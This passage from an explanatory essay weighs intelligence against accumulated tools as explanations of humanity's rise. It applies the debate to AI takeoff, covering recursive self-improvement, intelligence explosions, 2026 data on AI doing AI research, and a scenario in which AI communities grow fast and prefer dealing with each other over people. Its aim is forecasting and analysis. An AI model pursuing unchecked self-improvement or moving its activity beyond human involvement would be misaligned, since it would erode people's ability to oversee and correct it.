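Having most of these things didn't guarantee a take-off. In the eleventh century, China had printing, large markets and an iron industry that burned coal, but it didn't industrialise then. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that eighteenth-century Britain was unusual because wages were high and coal was cheap, so employers could save money by replacing workers with machines. If he is right, the same machines could have lost money in a country with low wages and expensive coal. Other historians put more weight on science or on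 British institutions.

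## Does general intelligence or tool building explain the take-off?

Human technology took off long after brains reached their modern size, which suggests that individual intelligence isn't the whole explanation. But chimpanzees also have hands, tools and traditions, and their technology has stayed simple, so something about humans must matter too. In 2017, three writers interested in the future of artificial intelligence debated how to explain both facts.

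Tobias Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence* is a conversation with Lukas Gloor on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which looks for ways to reduce future suffering. The conversation began with the claim that "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions". Baumann objected that people beat lions with weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. Baumann wrote that without technology, one human and one lion "rule the Earth equally little".

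Gloor answered that a lion couldn't use the weapons anyway, and that early humans and their relatives had already driven large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann was uneasy about treating a whole species as a single agent. The extinctions suggest that people had a large advantage over other animals long before anyone farmed or worked metal. But they can't settle the argument, because those hunters had spears and generations of inherited knowledge.

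### Vinding's argument

Baumann and Gloor were partly discussing the views of Magnus Vinding, who had published a book called *Reflections on Intelligence* in 2016 and soon replied to them. Vinding's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A lone human, or a band of thirty humans, achieves little more than a lone chimpanzee or a band of thirty chimpanzees.
2. Millions of people who share tools and knowledge, much of it inherited, achieve vastly more.
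3. Cognitive abilities are themselves tools, and people also need hands, voices, machines and institutions.
4. Human power therefore comes from the whole collection of tools. The brain is a necessary part of it but far from sufficient.

Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, quotes the book's argument for the first premise, that a human and a chimpanzee on their own are equally unable to read, write, build computers or fly to the moon. Both would fail, but these tasks are too hard to reveal a difference in ability between them. Two students may both score zero on an exam in a language neither has studied, even though one might learn the language much faster.

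The premise also leaves unclear what the thirty humans know. A real band of hunter-gatherers has fire, bows and a detailed knowledge of plants, so it can do far more than any group of chimpanzees. The premise becomes much more plausible if we exclude everything the band's members learned from earlier generations, but then they would have grown up without even a language.

The third premise is a good reply to the claim about lions. Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* points out that a clever mind in a body with no arms or legs wouldn't escape from a lion. His *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But chimpanzees have hands too, so we have to look at what else differs between them and humans. Finer control of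 the hands and voice may be part of the answer, but differences in the mind may be too.

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* lists three main mental differences between individual humans and chimpanzees: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate more within their own groups. Vinding thinks these abilities achieve little in an isolated person, but they are still abilities of individuals, and by Vinding's own account they make accumulation possible. The disagreement with Gloor is therefore narrower than it first seems.

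### Two meanings of intelligence

The answer depends partly on whether "intelligence" means cognitive ability or the power to achieve goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay by Gloor, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It calls humans the most intelligent animal and says that they dominate the others whenever their interests conflict. This is nearly true by definition if intelligence means the power to achieve goals, but it could be wrong if intelligence means cognitive ability.

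| Claim | If intelligence means cognitive ability | If it means the power to achieve goals |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is our only advantage over lions | False, because hands help too | True by definition |
| People are far more intelligent than they were 10,000 years ago | Doubtful | Obviously true |
| A human without any culture is barely more intelligent than a chimpanzee | Doubtful | Plausible |

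Vinding compares sliding between these meanings to a "motte and bailey" argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. To separate the meanings, Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster that morning, and power stations would produce no more energy. The example shows that cognitive ability and power are different, but it is less informative about what such people would have built fifty years later.

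Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, quotes an intermediate definition from the computer scientist John McCarthy, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". This leaves out muscles and steam engines, but it's hard to say where the computational part ends. Goldstone, in *Building Inner Tools*, supports the philosopher Andy Clark's view that the tools people use become parts of a larger thinking system. On that view, someone doing sums on paper is thinking partly with the paper. This may describe thinking well, but it makes it harder to ask whether intelligence or tools came first, because some tools then count as intelligence.

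Baumann used "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and "power" for the ability to achieve goals. This removes a lot of confusion, though no test measures innate ability directly, because upbringing also affects the results. Gloor similarly distinguished people's innate cognitive differences from the effects of those differences after a lifetime of learning to use tools.

Even with clear definitions, either explanation can become circular. If we conclude that humans are highly intelligent because they build rockets, we can't then use that intelligence to explain the rockets. To avoid this, we need evidence of intelligence that doesn't depend on what a species has built, such as tests of memory and reasoning.

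Vinding's position has the same problem when Vinding stretches the word "tool". In the reply to Baumann and Gloor, Vinding says "it's tools all the way down", counting brain structures, DNA and RNA as tools. If anything that helps is a tool, no discovery could show that something other than tools was responsible for the take-off. It is also circular to say that humans accumulated technology because they have a capacity for accumulating it, unless we can say what that capacity consists of and detect it independently. Language and accurate copying are better candidates, because researchers can test them separately.

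### Is there a threshold?

Gloor's main reply to Baumann was that humans passed a threshold of intelligence that lets them "reap all the benefits from culture", while lions and chimpanzees did not. A small difference in ability could then produce an enormous difference in power.

A scale in Gloor's 2016 essay illustrates this. It rates chimpanzees at 350, the "village idiot" at 400, the average human at 500 and Einstein at 750. Gloor made up the numbers to show that intelligence comes in degrees. But if they were right, the 50 points between the chimpanzee and the "village idiot" would affect what each could gain from culture far more than the 350 points between the "village idiot" and Einstein. The scale could explain the human take-off only if there were a threshold somewhere between 350 and 400.

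Vinding doubts that a single threshold makes sense, because ability has many dimensions. Someone can be very good at mathematics and bad with people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a related case against linear models of intelligence. Baumann thinks that human intelligence is a collection of separate mental modules whose strengths happen to go together, and mentions a possible explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. If most tasks use many modules, people who do well at one task will tend to do well at others, even if the modules vary independently.

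But several thresholds, each on a different scale, could look like a single one. To learn how to make a bow, a person may need enough memory, enough interest in other people and enough control of the hands. An animal that fell short in any one of these would fail to learn it.

### Would lions do better with tools made for lions?

Baumann had another explanation for the apparent threshold. Billions of people, past and present, have made tools and passed on knowledge for other humans, but nobody has done this for lions. The gap between humans and chimpanzees might therefore exist because people tailored these tools and this knowledge to human users.

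Gloor asked whether there could be a world full of tools designed for lions, in which lions made people miserable. Baumann said this was physically possible, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, but not likely. Vinding suggested that powerful armour might have made it possible for lions.

The tailoring of tools to humans surely matters to some extent. A door handle suits a hand better than a paw, and written instructions are useless to an animal that can't read. But human tools fit humans because humans made them, and armour that fits lions would also need a maker. The fit therefore doesn't explain why lions and chimpanzees never made a comparable set of tools for themselves.

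Gloor also asked what it would mean to tailor a tool to someone with *less* cognitive ability, since the whole point of such ability is to make good use of tools. Baumann granted this was a fair point but thought such tools were conceivable. They are in fact common. A pocket calculator, for example, lets someone bad at arithmetic get the same answer as someone good at it.

Gloor found it decisive that chimpanzees wouldn't get very far even if society gave them free education and did everything it could to make them capable. The limited record of apes raised among humans fits this prediction, even though their carers tailored some of the help, giving them symbols to point at because they couldn't speak. If Gloor is right, this is strong evidence that chimpanzees lack more than suitable tools, but what they lack could be narrower than general intelligence, such as a knack for learning from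 others.

### Do tools multiply the returns to intelligence?

Gloor thinks intelligence matters more when many useful tools are available. A lion would eat Einstein, but it might not eat a local hunter who knew how to deal with lions. Someone with Einstein's abilities could achieve much more in a society with universities and printed books.

A made-up formula shows how this could reconcile Gloor with Vinding. Suppose a creature's power equals *T*ᵃ, where *T* is the stock of useful tools and knowledge around it and *a* is its ability to use them. Let *a* be 1 for the human and 0.5 for the chimpanzee.

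| Stock of tools and knowledge, *T* | Human's power | Chimpanzee's power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

With a stock of 1, which is almost nothing to work with, the two are equally powerful, as in Vinding's first premise. With a stock of 10,000, the human is 100 times as powerful, though neither one's ability has changed. This gap can't be divided into a share from ability and a share from tools, because all of it disappears if the two have equal abilities or if the stock falls back to 1. The real relationship is certainly messier, but any account in which ability and tools depend on each other this closely has the same problem.

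But better tools don't always favour the ablest people. Gloor's own example is poker, where the best players probably have a smaller edge over average ones than they used to, partly because teaching sites have spread good play. Gloor thinks poker is unusual because people have already found most of the easy improvements, while much is left to discover in the wider world. That seems reasonable for science and engineering, but in routine work a good tool may well make differences in ability matter less, as the calculator does.

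### Three questions that need different answers

The two sides often have different questions in mind: what started the accumulation of technology, what has kept it going, and why some people achieve more than others in the same society. Each question requires a different comparison. *Beyond social learning* draws a similar distinction between how culture emerged and how it began to accumulate.

| Question | Comparison | What differs | What is much the same |
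|---|---|---|---|
| What started it? | Early humans and other apes | Brains, bodies, societies and surroundings | Grasping hands and simple tools |
| What keeps it going? | People today and 20,000 years ago | Technology, knowledge, population and institutions | Brain size |
| Why do individuals differ? | Two adults in one town | Abilities, training, money and luck | The technology around them |

Gloor's position is strongest on how the take-off began. Inherited technology couldn't have started it when there was little technology to inherit, so some other difference between humans and other animals had to come first. But that difference need not have been general intelligence. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, contrast greater individual intelligence, which the psychologist Steven Pinker emphasises, with special abilities for learning from each other.

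Stout and Hecht think that stone toolmaking required both. In one study, people who had practised for an average of 167 hours over 22 months understood the craft much better but had barely improved at striking the stone. A learner can't see how hard an expert hits, and an expert can't fully explain it, so learners have to alternate between watching or listening to others and practising alone. This supports both Gloor's idea that individuals need a certain level of ability and Vinding's idea that several kinds of ability are necessary.

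Vinding and Baumann have the better explanation of what keeps accumulation going, because brains have hardly changed in the past 20,000 years. Vinding describes a chain in which better materials make it easier to harvest energy, which leads to better knowledge and still better materials. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers, so each faster generation helps its engineers design the next.

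Making chips still requires intelligence. Engineers have to understand what they are doing, and chimpanzees could not do their work. But the fact that intelligence is necessary throughout doesn't explain why technological progress sped up. Cognitive ability may also have changed more than brain size did, since IQ scores rose over the last century, and Gloor attributes part of the rise to better nutrition. If so, technology caused some of the increase in intelligence.

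Gloor's argument for general intelligence is also strong when applied to differences between individuals. Two people in the same town can buy the same computer and read the same books, so the existence of the computer can't explain why one does better mathematics. Gloor's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose achievements an average person with the same opportunities could not have matched. Vinding agrees that differences in IQ are "clearly consequential" but thinks that looks, voice and social skill matter too, especially for gaining political power. Money and schooling also give some people much better access to technology than their neighbours.

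Vinding suggests that the size of the world economy is a better guide than IQ to what a randomly chosen person can achieve. That is probably right if we compare someone alive today with someone in 1700. But it doesn't help us compare two people alive today, because they live in the same world economy. For the same reason, von Neumann is poor evidence about the human take-off. Ability may explain why he achieved more than his colleagues, but it doesn't follow that it explains why their society had computers and others didn't.

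### How culture and intelligence could cause each other

Genes and culture can evolve together, a process called gene-culture coevolution, so the start of accumulation may not have a single cause. Henrich and Tennie discuss both species in these terms in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*. Gloor mentions a related process, the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour changes which inherited traits natural selection favours.

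Culture and intelligence can each promote the other. Suppose a slightly larger brain uses 10 extra units of food a day, but brings in 2 extra units for every technique its owner's group knows. In a group with four techniques, the larger brain brings in only 8 units, so natural selection works against it. In a group with six techniques, it brings in 12, so larger brains spread. If larger brains then allow the group to maintain eight techniques, a further enlargement brings in 16 units, and will also spread if it uses less than that.

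In this example, either one could start the process. A group might reach six techniques through a lucky invention or contact with its neighbours. Or richer food might reduce the effective burden of the brain from 10 units to 7, so that four techniques are enough to offset it. If the next enlargement adds a burden of 20 units, the process will stop until the group learns more techniques or food becomes easier to get.

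On this view, whether a species crosses Gloor's threshold depends on its intelligence, but also on how many techniques it already has and how much food it can spare for its brain. Two equally intelligent species could therefore end up with very different levels of technology.

The primatologist Carel van Schaik argues in Scientific American that culture promotes intelligence in other apes too, and that the intelligent animals are mostly the ones that learn from each other. We would expect this pattern from coevolution. But it could also arise because intelligent animals are better at learning from each other, so we can't tell from it which came first.

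If the feedback is so powerful, why did it take off only in humans? Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson suggest that the special abilities needed for accurate social learning take a lot of resources and are worthwhile only once a group has techniques that are hard to learn, but a group can't build up such techniques without those abilities. They think our ancestors avoided this problem because the abilities first evolved for another purpose, such as predicting what rivals would do. Stout and Hecht object that predicting others' behaviour should be useful to many species, so this still doesn't explain why only humans took off. Pinker argues that human ancestors had an unusual combination of traits that made intelligence worthwhile, but Stout and Hecht see a similar difficulty, since this leaves open how that combination arose.

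The archaeological record doesn't settle the order either. Stone tools appeared long before the frontal and parietal areas of the brain expanded, so toolmaking may have favoured larger brains. But brains were already much larger than a chimpanzee's by the time stone tools showed the first clear sign of accumulated improvements.

Stout and Hecht see no reason to assume that the feedback would keep going once it had started. They expect a more uneven history, in which particular events sometimes pushed it forward. Coevolution is also much too slow to explain industrial technology, since only about ten generations have passed since Watt's engine.

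## What does the comparison imply about artificial intelligence?

Baumann, Gloor and Vinding argued about lions and chimpanzees partly because the source of humans' power over other animals affects what people should expect from artificial intelligence (AI). If a modest change in the brain gave humans that power, a modest improvement might turn an unremarkable AI system into one far more powerful than people. If the power came mostly from tools and knowledge that built up over generations, AI is more likely to advance through many improvements spread across the economy. AI researchers call a period of very rapid progress a "takeoff", and chimpanzees have become a standard example in debates about how sudden it would be.

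### Yudkowsky's inference from the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued roughly like this:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time for evolution.
2. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' but have much the same basic design.
3. Humans are nevertheless vastly more powerful.
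4. Modest improvements to a mind can therefore bring huge gains in power, and the same may be true of AI.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes human evolution as the usual evidence for expecting a sudden jump in AI. Yudkowsky also expected that an AI good at designing AI would improve itself, which early humans couldn't do to their own brains.

The argument treats the rise of humans as one event, but human brains reached their present size long before anyone farmed.

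A good reply for Yudkowsky's side is that early humans had to wait for culture to build up, while an AI would start with everything humanity has already learned, as Vadim Kosoy points out in a comment on Sotala's essay. The long human delay is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take. But anyone who makes this reply also concedes that much of an AI's power would come from what people had built before it.

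### A step that can happen only once

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, attributed much more of the human take-off to culture and the economy. Hanson thought AI might make the whole economy grow much faster, as farming and industry had, but doubted that one machine would overtake everybody else.

Vinding adds that humans have already gone from no symbolic language to one in which people can do physics, and from no cumulative technology to a growing stock of it. An AI could improve on existing theories and machines, but it couldn't repeat either of these first steps. Hanson makes a similar point about understanding. Goldfish can't understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people can already reason about minds more capable than their own.

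This is a good argument against expecting the gap between AI and humans to be exactly like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but a weaker one against a sudden takeoff, because AI could take first steps of its own. For example, engineers can copy a trained AI system with all its skills, while a human apprentice must spend years learning what the master knows. The chimpanzees' starting point may also not have been quite zero, if their tool sets developed from simpler techniques.

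Vinding also uses chess to question the idea that all humans are close together on a scale of intelligence. An early beginner has a rating of about 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates put the best possible play at about 3,600. Computers could beat human novices in the 1950s but needed more than four decades to beat the world champion. So human ability can cover a wide range, at least in chess. But chess has fixed rules and a limit to how well anyone can play, and nobody knows whether engineering has a similar limit within reach.

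### What was evolution selecting for?

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered another explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, which had little to do with designing technology or accumulating culture. Fairly simple changes might have made them much better at both, but those changes wouldn't necessarily have spread. Once culture began to matter more for survival, selection for it became stronger, and human abilities improved rapidly.

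AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If they keep choosing the most useful designs, they should find the simple improvements early, and each system should be only somewhat better than the last. AI would then transform much of the economy before any system could do everything better than people can.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The argument depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will keep finding the simple changes that make AI much more useful. Ngo very roughly estimated a 50% chance that the first claim is true and a 30% chance that the second is.

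Ngo's doubts about the first claim come partly from models of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth copy. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. A small improvement in copying can therefore make a skill last twice as long, so culture might have become useful quite suddenly even if natural selection had favoured it all along. This argument works best for a single skill, because a species could learn to pass on easy skills first and hard ones much later, which would make the overall change more gradual.

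As for the second claim, people overlook things too. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also don't design a neural network's inner workings by hand. A training process adjusts them, often using whatever tasks are easiest to score, so developers who want a useful system may end up selecting for something else.

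In 2023, Quintin Pope argued that we can learn almost nothing about AI from comparing it with evolution. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, whereas culture let humans pass some of it on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

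Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and throwing them away. The figure of 100,000 is very rough, since an adjustment in a brain isn't equivalent to a genetic change. But the explanation fits the human case well, and it doesn't require a sudden improvement in individual brains.

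It is less clear that AI could not take off in a similar way. If a system learned a lot while working but its successors inherited none of it, a way to pass that learning on might produce a jump in capability. Pope accepts that a fast takeoff is possible for other reasons, especially if AI starts doing AI research.

### When machines help to design machines

Technology already helps people make better technology, as in Naam's example of Intel's chips, but the result isn't always explosive growth. In a passage from 2010 that Vinding quotes, Naam points out that Intel and Google were still growing, but at falling percentage rates. Naam thinks this is because processes that speed up growth usually run into others that slow it down.

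The Intel example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to cause runaway growth, but it can't rule out that another loop will. A company can run out of new customers while its products keep getting better, so its growth rate is a poor measure of technical progress. Intel also needed human engineers at every stage, and faster chips didn't create more of them. An AI that could do the engineers' work would remove that limit.

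Vinding replies that other bottlenecks would soon limit progress. If a million times as many agents were working on software, progress would depend on making hardware and supplying energy, which would require the rest of the economy to grow. The same was true of machine tools, since a better lathe was of limited use without iron, coal and customers.

Vinding also emphasises tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. Vinding argues that an AI couldn't work all this out from first principles, so it would need to cooperate with people. Sotala answers that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines can learn. In one of Sotala's examples, an AI system made Google's data centres 15% more power-efficient, even though people had already optimised them heavily. Sotala expected businesses to install more sensors and reorganise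 their work so that AI could learn from it.

Sotala's other reply is that a whole community of AIs could take off together. He draws on J. Storrs Hall, who imagined AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. Such a community might begin by trading with people. But if an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting an hour for someone to finish a job would feel like six weeks, so the AIs would increasingly prefer to deal with each other.

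This reply is strong because it is compatible with most of what Vinding says about collective power. AIs could accumulate tools and knowledge as human societies do, but much faster. They would still have to wait for factories and power stations to be built, unless they found faster ways to build those too.

### AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for people to start checking these predictions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models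 now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks whose answers researchers can check.

Progress has been less impressive on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sotala may still be right that machines can learn tacit knowledge, but knowing which research is worth doing seems harder to learn than writing code. One reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when success is easy to check.

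Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A single percentage can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research.

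*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these conclusions.

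Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share of the credit. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts it below 50% after allowing for growth in the computing power available for research. The calculation uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

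With this formula, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Ignoring the extra computing power would therefore overstate the AI workers' contribution.

But AI may also be the reason the extra computing power was worth having, since faster researchers can run more experiments. AI's share then depends on whether we count this indirect effect. The same problem arises when people try to divide human power into shares from brains and from tools.

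Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find and test the algorithms, not just to train the finished model.

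AI progress also sped up before AI was doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, companies developed reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. An acceleration alone therefore doesn't show that AI is improving itself, because people can cause one by finding a better method.

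### Which account fits the evidence?

Applied to AI, the tool-building account attributes progress to a growing stock of methods, data, chips and software, and to the many people and machines that use it. The intelligence account attributes it mainly to better individual minds, and expects modest gains in ability to make a big difference to what a system can do. Most of the evidence fits both:

| Observation | Tool-building account | Intelligence account |
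|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double about every 3.6 months | Fits, because developers build on earlier models and methods | Fits, because newer models are more capable |
| Claude's share of research leadership rises from under 1% to 26% in six months | Fits, because people are using AI to make AI | Fits, because Claude has become able to lead more of the work |
| More computing power explains much of the faster progress at Anthropic | Fits better | Fits if more capable AI made the extra power worthwhile |
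| A moderate rise in capability scores brings a large increase in useful research labour | Fits if better software and more copies caused the increase | Fits better |
| Models improve more on checkable tasks than on judgment | Fits, because progress depends on suitable training tasks | Harder to explain by one general ability |

The fourth observation, from Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*, is the closest here to Yudkowsky's inference about chimpanzees and humans. But whether a rise is "moderate" depends on the scale. When a chess player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially, so the same progress can look slow when measured by rating and explosive when measured by odds.

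Christiano's prediction has held up fairly well so far, since AI became useful for coding and parts of research before it could do the whole job. But going from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and gradual progress up to now doesn't rule out a jump later.

Nobody has yet fully tested Vinding's prediction about bottlenecks, because people still do much of the research. Davidson thinks the doubling in speed already counts against the strongest version, in which extra labour achieves little unless computing power grows faster too. Later bottlenecks remain plausible, and Davidson thinks the feedback loop "could go either way" once AI does all the research.

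### Why the time per cycle matters

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a common way to estimate whether better AI software could keep accelerating without more computing power. Researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the result is above 1, the models predict an explosion. This threshold resembles the one in the example of the group with five techniques, whose technology took off only if each new technique led, on average, to more than one other.

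Past data could make the result look too high because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, an algorithm makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers it and then increases its computing power a thousandfold, the full fourfold gain seems to come from the algorithm. An explosion driven only by software wouldn't have the extra computing power needed for that gain. Davidson guesses the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before computing power has grown much.

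The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many models use an equation like this one, where *A* is the AI's ability and *k* and *r* are constants:

rate of improvement in *A* = *kA*ʳ

If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is even slightly above 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Hardly anyone expects this literally, but the models may still usefully describe the years before something interrupts the growth.

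Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers work in cycles. They have to design a system, train it and test it before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite by then, however large the improvements are.

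To see how much this matters, suppose every cycle doubles an AI's ability:

| Length of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|
| Always 12 months | Ability doubles every year |
| 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, halving each time | Ability becomes infinite after 48 months |
| 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, then always 3 months | Ability is 16 times as high after 45 months, then grows 16-fold each year |
| 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, with the *n*th cycle taking 24/*n* months | Growth keeps accelerating, but ability never becomes infinite |

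The second row adapts an example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, in which faster computers speed up the digital researchers who design the next ones. The third row starts identically, so for nearly four years nobody could tell the two apart by measuring ability alone. In the last row, the cycles get shorter forever, but not quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to be able to approach zero. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The short cycles would probably soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same. This makes Vinding's point about bottlenecks more precise.

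Silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data may also limit AI's ability, perhaps to a level well below the best intelligence that is physically possible. Ord therefore considers it plausible that AI progress will first accelerate from human to machine speed, then grow exponentially at that faster rate, and finally level off.

Time horizons aren't a good way to tell which path AI is on. An infinite time horizon would only mean that a model could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

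Even if AI progress has a finite limit, it could become unmanageably fast before reaching it. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast if AI takes over all the research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that. Ord notes that with a tenfold speed-up, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers alone would have made in a decade.
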